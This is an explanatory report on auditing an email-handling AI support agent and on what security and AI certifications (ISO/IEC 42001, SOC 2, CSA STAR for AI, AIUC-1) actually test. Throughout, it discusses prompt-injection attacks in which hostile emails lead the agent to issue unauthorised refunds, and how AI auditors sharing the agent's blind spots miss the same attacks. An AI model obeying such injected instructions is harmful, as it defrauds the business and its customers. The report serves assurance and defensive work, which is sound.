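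| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What an AI auditor shares with the audited system | Who could alter the evidence undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators, who review themselves | The same model, instructions, filters, tools and hosting | The agent, which wrote its own account |
| 1 | The same management, through a separate team | Tools, filters or hosting, with a different model version | The company that runs the agent or its hosting |
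| 2 | An outside organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud provider | A provider that invents records before sealing them |
| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No trained component, and no route to the data | Someone who breaks the security hardware |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. Suppose the shop pays an outside firm (2). The firm's testing tool runs on a model that the toolmaker won't name, and the firm relies on logs that the shop's engineers can edit (1). Ghanem and Al-Bander allow at most a 1 for shared components when a supplier doesn't disclose them, on the principle that "unknown is not independent". The overall grade is therefore 1 at best. ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, sets rules for the auditor's impartiality but not for the other two factors.

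The grades describe independence, not quality. An auditor could score 3 on everything and still test the wrong things.

### When the auditor is also an AI system

Auditors increasingly use AI to read more records than people could. The shop's auditor might have a language model search 10,000 email conversations for signs that an attacker had taken control of the agent. That model would read the same hostile text the agent read. If both models belong to the same family, the sentence that fooled the agent may well fool the reviewing model too.

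Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how much this matters. Let pA be the probability that the agent misses a fault, pB the probability that the auditor misses it, and ρ the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss it is:

pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB))

Suppose each misses 20% of hostile emails. The first term is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the square root is 0.16.

| Correlation ρ | Calculation | Both miss | Hostile emails per 100 that the auditor adds to those caught |
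|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 + 0 × 0.16 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 | 0.12 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.04 + 1 × 0.16 | 0.20 | 0 |

With a correlation of 1, the auditor misses the same hostile emails as the agent and adds no protection, even though it catches 80% of hostile emails when tested alone.

Adding more AI auditors helps less when their verdicts are correlated. If n auditors are equally accurate and each pair has correlation ρ, their average verdict is only as reliable as that of n/(1+(n−1)ρ) independent auditors. For five auditors at ρ = 0.5, this is 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7. Adding more auditors at that correlation never raises the number above two.

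Auditors that use models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 between pairs of judges. Those judges were rating text, so the figure may not apply to audits. Pairwise correlation also doesn't determine how many faults a whole panel would miss. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults and pairs have that correlation, all nine might miss 4.6% of faults or only 0.9%, depending on whether some faults are impossible for any reviewer to find or just harder to find than others.

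If a check has a clear rule, an ordinary program can do it without sharing the agent's blind spots. For example, a script that matches each large refund to an approval contains no language model that an email could manipulate. The script can still make the same error as the agent if both get their data through the same faulty connection, or if the person who wrote it also forgot that the shop takes pounds. A human who repeats a check also uses none of the agent's software, though people and models can find the same cases difficult.

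Ghanem and Al-Bander would let AI systems gather evidence but require a named person, with the authority to withhold approval, to sign the conclusion. They also want any detection rate reported with the false alarm rate, because a tool that flags every email would catch every attack. Audit firms may not have such figures. When the UK's Financial Reporting Council reviewed the six largest firms, it found no formal monitoring of how their automated tools affected audit quality.

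### Can anyone have altered the logs?

The grade for evidence depends on the weakest record that the auditor's conclusion needs. The support agent's records would score as follows.

| Record | Who could change it unnoticed | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own notes and summaries | The agent | 0 |
| The log of tool calls on the shop's server | The shop's engineers | 1 |
| The payment processor's unsigned records | The processor | 1 |
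| A signed tool-call log with fingerprints held outside the shop | Someone who invents an entry before the software signs it | 2 |

The scale is too coarse to distinguish the shop's log from the processor's records. Both get a 1, but an auditor who suspects the shop should trust the processor's records more, because the shop can't edit them.

The shop could raise its own log to grade 2 by having its logging software sign each entry and regularly send a fingerprint of the log to an outside witness. A fingerprint is a short value computed from the entries, and it changes if anyone alters one. If an engineer switched off refund approvals for a weekend in May and later deleted the evidence, the log would no longer match the fingerprint from May. For grade 3, the agent would run in a protected part of the hardware that certifies which code produced each record. This would make invented entries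 much harder to pass off as real, but it wouldn't show that the code had behaved well.

A log that nobody has altered can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that recorded fingerprints of the pages at 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 addresses because its tool might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the tool had read exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its maximum, so the fingerprint was genuine but might have covered only the beginning of the page.

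The shop's log could fail in the same way if it kept only the first 2,000 characters of each email and an attacker put the hostile line further down. It would also miss any refund that an engineer or a thief with the payment key issued without going through the agent. Better signatures would not fix either problem, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to show whether the recording finished, which group of events it came from, and what it left out and why.

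An auditor can also look for gaps by comparing the log with a count from another system. If the payment processor has 412 refunds for August and the agent's log has 405, seven refunds were issued some other way or went unrecorded. The auditor can likewise compare the log with the mail server's count of incoming emails.

### Does the lowest grade make sense as the overall grade?

The argument for the lowest-grade rule is that one weakness can be enough to produce an undeserved good report. A compliant auditor will approve a system that should fail, an auditor with the agent's blind spots will miss what the agent missed, and altered records can hide what happened. Averaging the grades can hide such a weakness. For example, an auditor appointed by a regulator would get a 3 for its appointment, but a 0 for running the agent's own model and a 0 for relying on the agent's own account of events,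 so its average would be 1 even though its lowest grade is 0.

Ghanem and Al-Bander compared several rules across all 64 possible combinations of grades. They used a mathematical model to calculate how often each kind of audit would catch and report a fault of the type it handles worst. They then rescaled both these results and each rule's scores to a common 0-to-1 range.

| Rule | Combinations it rates too high | Combinations it rates too low |
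|---|---|---|
| Lowest grade | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Average | 92.2% | 4.7% |
| The three grades multiplied together | 15.6% | 34.4% |
| Full marks for three 3s, otherwise zero | 0% | 35.9% |

A weighted sum did about as badly as the average, with 90.6% rated too high. Multiplication ranked the combinations slightly better than the lowest grade did. The remaining reasons to use the lowest grade are that it is easy to read and underrates fewer audits than the other cautious rules.

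The rule also has a flaw that matters to buyers. It treats a 2 for payment and a 2 for evidence as equally good, which they may not be. In the model, an in-house team with grades of 1, 3 and 3 gets an overall 1, but it catches and reports at least 51.6% of each type of fault. An audit with three 2s gets a higher overall grade, but its minimum is 45.8%. A regulator's auditor with grades of 3, 3 and 1 also gets an overall 1 but detects none of the faults that require tamper-evident logs, so a reader needs all three grades to tell these audits apart.

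Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate, from assumed rates rather than measurements, that a conventional internal audit of an agent would find and report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. In their example, the audit team uses ordinary logs and a second AI agent from the same model family. They assume that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first, which means the second agent catches 9.9% of what the first missed. They also assume that the team reports 60% of what it catches, and 0.6 × 9.9% gives 5.9%. Other plausible values for the shared-cause and reporting rates give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation also leaves out any testing by the human team itself. It explains why shared blind spots matter, but quoting 5.9% as the detection rate of internal audits would be misleading.

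### Should the shop audit its agent in-house?

An in-house reviewer already knows things that an outsider has to learn. The finance department knows that the shop sells in pounds and that the warehouse has its own copy of the agent. It can read the code and logs without negotiating a contract, and check a new version the day the engineers finish it. Outside evaluators of leading AI models rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days, according to Brundage and colleagues. They have far less computing power and fewer staff than the developers, and a developer may update the model halfway through the evaluation and invalidate their results.

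The main objection to in-house review is that reviewers depend on the people they may have to criticise. If the finance director wants the agent live before Christmas, a reviewer in the finance department may hesitate to report a problem that would delay it. Reviewers may also share their colleagues' mistaken beliefs about how a control works. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit alone too weak to give outsiders credible assurance, even where the audit team has some independence from the product teams.

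In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, an in-house team with good tools (grades of 1, 3 and 3) far outperforms an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family on tamper-evident logs and scores 8.9%. But the comparison depends on assumptions about honesty. The model assumes that an in-house team reports 60% of the faults it catches, a firm paid by the audited company 90%, and an auditor appointed and paid by a third party 100%.

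The Gujarat results suggest that the last two figures are too generous. If the repeat readings are correct, auditors whom the plants chose and paid reported only about 35% as many violations as existed, compared with about 86% under the new arrangement. Security auditors may be more honest than Gujarat's pollution auditors were, and the experiment didn't include in-house teams. Still, a buyer shouldn't assume that an outside firm is more candid than the shop's own staff just because it is a separate company.

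The shop can use in-house reviewers for frequent checks and an outside auditor for claims that other companies will rely on. The reviewers should report to someone who isn't responsible for the agent's launch. The outside auditor could repeat a random sample of their tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and spend the remaining time on attacks the shop's staff haven't tried. A retail chain that sells through the shop could choose and pay that auditor, so the shop couldn't replace a firm whose findings it disliked.

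## What do certificates for the organisation running the agent cover?

A retail chain that wants to sell through the shop will seldom pay for its own audit of the support agent, and is more likely to ask which certificates the shop already holds. The usual ones are ISO/IEC 42001 for AI management, ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, and a SOC 2 report. All three involve outside examiners, who mostly look at how the company operates.

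A management-system certificate shows that an organisation has a working process for handling risk, but it does not show that a particular agent resists attack. Suppose the shop lists prompt injection in its risk register, puts the head of support in charge of it, tests the agent every quarter and finds that 4 in 100 hostile emails obtain a refund. The managers decide that the shop can bear the loss and record their decision. An auditor could find every step in order, and the shop would keep its certificate even though 4 in 100 hostile emails would still obtain a refund.

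### How an auditor certifies the management of AI

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation directs its use of AI. According to Colby's *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001* (2026), clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements, in the same order as in ISO's other management-system standards, and an annex lists 38 controls under nine themes. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can apply for certification, so the shop can apply even though it rents its model.

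The shop has to decide which AI systems the management system covers, assess their risks and their effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. It also writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it uses and gives reasons for leaving out any others. Under one of the 38 controls, the shop defines how it will verify and validate its AI systems and sets the criteria itself. If it accepts 5 successful attacks in 100 and the agent lets through 4, the agent passes.

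The auditor works for a certification body and visits in two stages, first to review the documents and then to check, through interviews and samples of records, that people follow them. For example, after an engineer switched off refund approvals over a weekend in May, the auditor would want to know whether the shop noticed, recorded the lapse, found its cause and changed something as a result. If it did, the episode counts as evidence that the management system works, even though the control failed for two days.

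Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, a certificate runs for three years. The certification body returns at least once a year for a smaller surveillance audit and repeats the full audit before the certificate expires. An agent changes much faster than this schedule. If the shop gets its certificate in March and the developer replaces the model in June, the certificate stays valid and the auditor may not return until the following March. Until then, the shop has to rely on its own process to detect the change and trigger new tests.

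ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for certification bodies that audit AI management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit should take. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the UK, can check a certification body against these requirements. This makes it more likely that the auditor reading the shop's risk register knows about prompt injection, but it does not add a test of the agent. An unaccredited certification body may do equally careful work, but no official body has confirmed its competence.

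### Information security around the agent

ISO/IEC 27001 applies the same approach to information security in general. The shop assesses the risks to its customer records, servers and credentials, chooses controls and shows that it keeps reviewing them. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls on subjects such as access rights, suppliers, logging and secure development. None mentions language models or prompt injection. The certificate follows the same three-year cycle.

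An ISO/IEC 27001 audit can still reveal weaknesses that a test of the agent would miss, such as a payment key in the engineers' code repository. The auditor has a few days to examine a whole company, so they check a sample, which may not include the key.

A certificate's scope statement is more informative than its logo. A certificate for "hosting and maintenance of the web shop" may leave out a support agent that another team runs from a separate cloud account, yet the shop could truthfully display it on the page where customers write to the agent. A buyer can find out whether the auditor had any reason to look at the agent by asking for the scope statement and the statement of applicability.

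### SOC 2 at one date and over a period

For a SOC 2 report, the accountant judges the company's controls by the Trust Services Criteria of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the company can add any of availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

In a Type I report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls existed and were suitably designed on one date, such as August 31. In a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked throughout a period, such as March to August, and lists the tests and their results.

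A Type II report can still omit a lapse, because accountants usually test samples. Suppose the shop made 300 refunds above $200 in those six months, and six of them went out without approval during the weekend in May. An accountant who picked 25 of the 300 at random would have a 59% chance of missing all six, and the report would then show no exceptions. Matching every refund to an approval by script, as the auditor did in re-performance, would have revealed them.

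The criteria are general, and the company chooses its own controls to meet them. The shop's description might include the approval step, the access rights of its staff and the email filter. The accountant could confirm from the logs that the filter ran on each day in a sample, but not how many hostile emails got past it. The company can also leave a supplier's controls out of the report, which accountants call the carve-out method. If the shop leaves out the AI developer's controls, the report covers what the shop does with the model's requests but not how the developer trains or protects the model.

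A SOC 2 report has no official expiry date, but the auditor's opinion covers only the stated date or period, so customers normally ask for a new report each year.

### One control set for self-assessment and audit

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry body, runs a programme called STAR for AI that uses the same set of controls for companies' self-assessments and for outside audits. This makes it useful for comparing the two, which rely on different evidence.

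The controls are in the AI Controls Matrix. According to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), the July 2026 version has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, up from 243 in the first version. They cover topics ranging from data centres and staff screening to model security, a domain whose 13 controls deal with threats such as poisoned or stolen models. The Cloud Security Alliance also classifies each control by type, owner, the parts of the architecture and lifecycle it concerns, and the threats it addresses.

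Ownership matters because the shop controls only part of its system. The matrix distinguishes five roles: cloud service provider, model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider and AI customer. The shop is an application provider because it builds on someone else's model. It is responsible for the refund tool and the email filter. The model provider is responsible for the security of the training pipeline, so a reader who wants evidence about that has to look at the model provider's own assessment.

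In Bregkou's comparison of the matrix with ISO/IEC 42001, CSA found no gap for 145 of the matrix's 247 controls, a partial gap for 97 and a full gap for five. Bregkou describes ISO/IEC 42001 as setting requirements and high-level objectives, which the matrix turns into practical controls. The comparison concerns subject matter, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show that a company has passed 145 of the matrix's controls.

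A companion questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ, turns the controls into 320 questions. A registry entry published by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) describes them as yes/no questions that a customer or auditor may want to ask. As with AISVS, a reader needs to know the version, because control numbers have changed. In Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, a third-party listing, AIS-09 is the control for checking a model's output. In version 1.1, AIS-09 is the control for checking its input, and the output control has moved to AIS-10. A supplier that answered "yes" to AIS-09 under the older version was therefore claiming to check the model's output, not input such as incoming emails.

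### What the automated score measures

At Level 1, the shop fills in the AI-CAIQ and publishes it in CSA's public registry. Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* states that this involves no third-party audit. Publication still has some value, because a false public answer can embarrass the shop or help a customer in a dispute, and buyers can compare suppliers' answers to the same questions.

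The shop can also submit its answers to Valid-AI-ted, an automated scoring service from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA). CSA launched it in 2025 to review cloud providers' self-assessments with large language models (Campus Technology, *New Cloud Security Auditing Tool Utilizes AI to Validate Providers' Security Assessments*, 2025). The version for AI followed in November and awards a badge to companies whose answers meet benchmarks for completeness, clarity and governance maturity (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025).

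Those are mostly qualities of the answers. Suppose two shops claim to limit the refunds their agents can issue. The first writes, "Yes. The payment service blocks large refunds." This is true, but it leaves out the amount, the responsible person and the evidence. The second describes a $200 limit, names an owner, gives a review schedule and refers to a policy, but an engineer removed the limit last week. A reviewer who sees only the answers has good reason to prefer the second. CSA's description of the service doesn't suggest that the software tests the limit by trying to issue a refund.

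Valid-AI-ted also suggests improvements, which a company can use to repair its controls or just to rewrite its answers. The score probably reduces the number of vague and incomplete self-assessments, which would save buyers time. But the company still supplies all the information, which is the main weakness of self-assessment. CSA lists the badge under Level 1, which involves no third-party audit.

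### How Level 2 became an audit of the matrix

CSA presents Level 2 as third-party assurance, but its first version did not require anyone outside the company to audit the matrix answers. In August 2025, CSA's chief executive called the planned designation "provisional" (Reavis, 2025, *Announcing the AI Controls Matrix and ISO/IEC 42001 Mapping*). A company would publish its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and pair it with a questionnaire scored by Valid-AI-ted.

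The programme opened on those terms on November 20, 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) lists three components: the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the completed AI-CAIQ questionnaire and the Valid-AI-ted score. The company submitted all three itself, after a certification body had audited its management system and software had scored its questionnaire answers about the 243 controls. Companies could answer "yes" to a control with minor gaps if they documented the gaps, a repair plan and a target date.

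Microsoft and Zendesk were the first to receive the designation. In CSA's announcement, Zendesk's security chief, Vinay Patel, described it as providing "clear, independently validated assurance of how we manage AI responsibly". That was a fair description of the assurance for the management system. The designation did not require independent validation of the security controls in the questionnaire, though a customer could easily have thought Patel's statement included them.

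CSA changed this in March 2026 with two documents for certification bodies. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026) treats STAR for AI as an extension to the scope of an ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 management system. The auditor now examines the matrix controls as part of the ISO audit and uses a maturity model to score how effectively the company implements and manages each control area. Cloud Security Alliance's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026) adds conditions for certification bodies to those in ISO/IEC 42006 and its information-security counterpart, ISO/IEC 27006-1.

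From October, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Submission Guide* (2026) also requires the auditor responsible for the certification audit to submit the result to the registry. In November 2025, a company could submit a certificate itself, together with its own scored answers. The company still chooses and pays the auditor, so the arrangement scores at most 2 for control of the auditor on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale.

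The certificate required for Level 2 has changed too. The first version required ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but CSA's March guidance allowed audits under either ISO standard. The current programme has four routes: ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, both together, or SOC 2. Colby, who works for an audit firm, was therefore out of date in writing in August 2026 that Level 2 is available only to companies with ISO/IEC 42001 certification. According to the audit firm Coalfire, the SOC 2 examination adds AI-specific criteria to the Trust Services Criteria. Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* pairs every route with an AI-CAIQ that has passed through Valid-AI-ted, so Level 2 still includes the automated score as well as the audit.

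The meaning of "Level 2" can therefore vary with a listing's date and route. For a listing from the programme's first months, a buyer should ask whether an auditor has since examined the matrix controls. For a newer listing, the buyer should ask which certificate or report it extends and whether that certificate or report covers the support agent.

### One control at both levels

Control AIS-11, which reads in full "Establish security boundaries for agents," shows what the audit adds. At Level 1, the shop answers "yes" and explains that the agent can refund up to $200 and can't change prices. Valid-AI-ted scores the explanation. Neither step requires anyone to look at the payment service.

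For an audit, Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) gives six steps. The findings in this table are invented.

| Step for the auditor | What the auditor might find at the shop |
|---|---|
| Obtain the approved list of agents' roles, permitted actions and connections to other software | The policy lists the support agent and its $200 limit, but not the warehouse copy |
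| Verify that technical measures enforce the boundaries | The payment code blocks a $201 refund in the test copy |
| Review the defences against users reprogramming the agent through its input | A filter screens each email, and the instructions mark the email as data |
| Inspect logs for unauthorised actions, and confirm that violations lead to an investigation | The log shows the weekend in May, and the shop investigated it |
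| Evaluate overrides or step-by-step confirmation for sensitive actions | A supervisor approves each refund above $200 |
| Assess whether violations lead to better boundaries | Only two named managers can now switch off the check |

This is much stronger evidence than a "yes". The auditor has seen the limit work, read the logs and traced one failure to its repair. If the engineer had removed the limit a week earlier, the second step would have shown that it was gone.

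The audit still leaves important gaps, because AIS-11 doesn't specify how tight a boundary has to be. The shop never set a cap on total refunds, so an auditor who compares the agent's behaviour with the shop's policy will find that they match. The guidelines tell auditors to use their professional judgement, and an experienced auditor may object to the missing cap, but another could follow the same six steps and pass the control without mentioning it.

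The warehouse copy is also easy to miss, because the first step relies on the shop's own list. The guidelines are stricter for a neighbouring control, AIS-13, which requires companies to run AI tools and plugins in isolated environments. Under those guidelines, the auditor obtains a complete inventory, including agents with access to other systems, and checks it against architecture diagrams, permission records and product documentation before choosing a sample. An auditor who did the same for AIS-11 would be more likely to find an agent that can refund $2,000.

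None of the six steps requires the auditor to send a hostile email, but other parts of the matrix have the auditor check for security testing. For AIS-05, on security testing, the auditor confirms that the company's tests cover prompt injection. For AIS-09, the auditor confirms that the company runs regular red-team exercises and acts on the findings. For A&A-02, which requires independent assessments every year, the auditor looks for records of testing by outside specialists. These checks establish that someone attacked the agent and that the company responded. The guidelines set no maximum attack success rate or minimum number of attempts. The shop's June test of 50 emails could serve as evidence, although it ruled out only high success rates.

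AIS-15 calls for mechanisms that enable the model to "clearly distinguish" users' instructions from data and from the operator's instructions, which may be impossible to achieve in full. David C argues that language models have no such distinction built in. Under the auditing guidelines, the auditor looks for recognised techniques, such as special markers around a user's text or separate message roles. The shop can have all of these in place and satisfy the auditor, yet a well-written email could still get the model to issue a refund.

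Preparation also affects what the auditor sees. Cloud Security Alliance's *Zero-to-Hero* (2026), a guide for companies seeking certification, advises them on preparing engineers for auditors' interviews. This is sensible, because time is wasted when an engineer can't explain a working control, but it also makes fluent answers weaker evidence that a control works.

### Can anyone be audited against NIST's overlays or the ETSI baseline?

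NIST has been planning security controls specifically for agents, based on SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies use. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, overlay writers can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. For example, if a control requires an organisation to replace its credentials at an interval it chooses, an overlay for agents could set the interval, which would prevent the shop from choosing five years.

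NIST proposes one overlay for single agents and another for systems of several agents working together. The shop's support agent would fall under the single-agent overlay while it works alone. Once a finance agent starts paying refunds based on the support agent's notes, the shop would need the multi-agent overlay, which would have to address false messages passed between agents.

Neither overlay exists yet. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on October 20, 2026, still lists both as proposed use cases. NIST released a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline in January 2026, but the outline concerns predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applications. The October update added no controls for agents, but it renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS because an executive order directs US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in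 place of "Artificial Intelligence". An assessor can examine the shop against SP 800-53 itself but can't yet audit an agent against the overlays.

The European standards body ETSI is further along. Its standard EN 304 223 sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems, organised under 13 principles that run from design to the end of a system's life. Because the text is finished, the shop and an auditor can agree to use the requirements as audit criteria, and the auditor could then report which ones the support agent meets.

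Such an audit would lead to a certificate only under a certification scheme, which sets how assessors test each requirement, how long the result is valid and who checks the assessors. A supplier that calls its agent "EN 304 223 certified" should be able to name the scheme and the body that issued the certificate. The baseline also covers models that never take an action, so the auditor would still need a threat model to decide how to test the refund tool.

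### What each result means for the support agent

The table assumes that the support agent falls within the stated scope.

| Instrument | Who examines | What a buyer can conclude about the agent | How long the result holds | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Certification body | The shop has a working process for managing the agent's risks | Three years, with yearly surveillance audits | Whether the agent resists hostile emails |
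| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | Certification body | The shop manages the security of the information and credentials around the agent | Three years, with yearly surveillance audits | Risks specific to language models, unless the shop added them |
| SOC 2 Type I | Independent accountant | The described controls existed and had a suitable design | One date | Whether the controls worked before or after that date |
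| SOC 2 Type II | Independent accountant | The described controls worked, apart from any exceptions in the report | The stated period | Controls that the shop did not describe, suppliers it left out, and later changes |
| STAR for AI Level 1 | The shop | The shop claims to have certain controls | The date of the answers | Whether the answers are true |
| Level 1 with Valid-AI-ted | The shop, then scoring software | The shop's answers are reasonably complete and clear | The date of the answers | Whether the answers are true |
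| Level 2, first version (November 2025) | Certification body for the management system, software for the matrix answers | The shop manages AI risk and has described its controls well | Depends on the ISO certificate and the date of the answers | Whether the matrix controls work |
| Level 2, current version | Certification body or accountant | An outsider has examined the matrix controls | Depends on the certificate or report it extends | The attack success rate, and whether the shop's limits are tight enough |
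| NIST agent overlays | Nobody yet | Nothing | Not applicable | Everything |
| Audit against ETSI EN 304 223 | An auditor the shop engages | The agent met the listed requirements when the auditor examined it | The date or period in the report | Attacks the auditor did not try, and later changes |

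## What does a certificate for the agent itself cover?

AIUC-1 is a standard for certifying individual AI agents, and the assessment includes attacks on the agent. According to Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, a venture-backed start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched it in 2025. If the shop sought this certificate, outsiders would test whether an attacker could get refunds from its support agent by email. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor SOC 2 requires such a test.

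In July 2026, AIUC sent the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, a response titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that reproduces the standard's text. The standard's July 15, 2026 release has 51 requirements in six domains.

| Domain | Requirements | Example for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 | One customer's address does not reach another customer (A005) |
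| B. Security | 10 | Testers try to hijack the agent with hostile emails (B001) |
| C. Safety | 12 | The agent does not send abusive replies (C003) |
| D. Reliability | 4 | The agent cannot use its refund tool beyond set limits (D003) |
| E. Accountability | 15 | A named person approves a change of model (E004) |
| F. Society | 2 | The agent does not help a stranger plan a cyberattack (F001) |

Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, praises the standard because, in its view, every requirement addresses a risk that is unique to agents or much greater with them. That is true of the requirements on tool calls but less true of E005, which requires a company to document how it secures stored data, something any online business should do.

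AIUC reviews the standard every quarter, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), and the January 2026 revision added controls for voice agents. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls for that revision. Buyers therefore need to know which revision an agent was certified against.

### Required and optional safeguards

Under each requirement, the standard lists controls that a company "should" have and others that it "may" add. AIUC treats the "may" controls as supplemental and keeps a public registry of which controls are mandatory.

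For the shop, the most important "should" control is in D003, which covers unsafe tool calls and includes limits on the rate and value of transactions. An assessor who applied it properly would find that the shop doesn't cap total refunds. Human approval of sensitive actions is only a "may", so the shop could drop its $200 approval step and still qualify if it had adequate limits of other kinds. Tamper-evident logs are also a "may", so the auditor might have to rely on records that the shop's engineers can edit.

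Some entire requirements are optional, including alerts that send high-risk outputs to a human reviewer (C007), ways for users to stop or redirect the agent (C009), a quality management system (E013) and documentation of how the system works (E017). Which of the other requirements apply depends on what the agent can do and where the company uses it. Two certified agents may therefore have met different sets of requirements.

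The standard also allows for risks specific to one business. Under C012, outside testers examine high-risk outputs that the company defines for itself. If the shop listed refunds for parcels falsely reported as lost, the testers would have to cover that fraud, but otherwise they might never test for it.

### From scoping to certificate

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks:

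1. The company decides which agents to submit, usually starting with those that could do the most harm.
2. AIUC's staff compare the company's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard, and help it close the gaps.
3. AIUC tests the agent for problems such as prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and invented answers.
4. The auditor examines the evidence and decides whether it meets the standard.

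The auditor's report then goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate, according to Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services*. Sensiba, a provisionally accredited auditor, says it does more of the preparation itself and that the company fixes weaknesses found in the tests before certification. This makes the agent safer, but a buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell how many attacks worked the first time.

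Auditors also describe their work differently from one another. Sensiba says an accredited auditor must review the live system's code, configuration and logs. With that access, an auditor could find the shop's currency error. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls, which might not examine the system as closely.

The certificate lasts 12 months and requires technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a company whose customer-service agent is certified. Testing this often suits an agent better than the yearly visits for an ISO certificate, but the developer could still replace the model between tests. The shop would then have to test the change under C002 and have a named person approve it under E004.

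### A failure plan and a tool-call test

The evidence that AIUC-1 demands varies greatly between requirements. Under E001, the shop needs a written plan for privacy and security breaches. The auditor would look for:

- a named person to lead the response;
- procedures for notifying customers and regulators;
- ways to limit the damage, such as freezing the agent;
- instructions for preserving logs and other evidence.

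The shop could satisfy E001 with a written plan of a few pages. The requirement doesn't call for a drill, so the shop could promise to freeze the agent within ten minutes without ever having tried it. AIUC goes further in its recommendations to financial regulators, where it wants institutions to test whether their staff can actually stop an agent.

To satisfy D004, the shop must have outside experts test the agent at least every three months. They check whether its tool calls can execute unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or make decisions beyond the agent's intended scope. For example, they might email the support agent to request a refund on a stranger's order or ask for ten refunds of $199 each. The shop must also keep records of the testers' qualifications and independence, what they tested, the results and the repairs.

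AIUC illustrates the two kinds of evidence with an unauthorised refund. Under D003, the company shows the settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, its transaction limits and its log of tool calls. Under D004, testers try to get around those limits, and the results show whether the limits held against the attacks they tried.

### What counts as passing

The July text contains no numerical pass mark. D004 sets neither a minimum number of attempts nor a maximum number of successful attacks. Under C001, the company grades the severity of risks according to its own circumstances and risk tolerance, and B001 suggests setting repair deadlines by severity. AIUC says a report should record the acceptance criteria, but doesn't say what they should be.

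Under the published text, the auditor judges whether the evidence meets the requirements, and AIUC reviews the material before issuing the certificate. AIUC may use stricter thresholds internally, but a buyer can't assume so. The text doesn't rule out certifying an agent that pays refunds in response to 1% of hostile emails, if the assessors accept the remaining risk.

Certified companies describe the result in terms that sound more exact. ElevenLabs, which makes voice software, says the standard produces "quantified pass/fail rates" for each category of risk. Recraft, an image-generation company, calls certification a clearer pass-or-fail signal. Rates for each category are more useful to a buyer, who can compare them with the losses a failure would cause. A single pass-or-fail result doesn't separate serious failures, such as a leaked address, from minor ones, such as a rude reply.

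### UiPath's certificate

UiPath (2026), which sells software for automating office work, announced its AIUC-1 certification on March 9, 2026. UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification* lists three tested products: Agents, Autopilot, and IXP, which extracts data from documents. Schellman audited the company's policies, safeguards and technical controls. Other evaluators and red-teamers tested the products across more than 2,000 scenarios, covering prompt injection, data leaks, tool misuse, invented answers and inappropriate content. The tests continue every quarter.

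Other descriptions of AIUC-1 give different numbers. In November 2025, before its audit, UiPath wrote that certification included quarterly tests across more than 1,000 scenarios. That figure was for the programme in general, and the March figure was for the tests of UiPath's three products. Both are minimums, so they don't conflict. ElevenLabs refers to thousands of simulations and Sensiba to thousands of adversarial prompts. These are probably counts of individual attempts, and one scenario can include many attempts.

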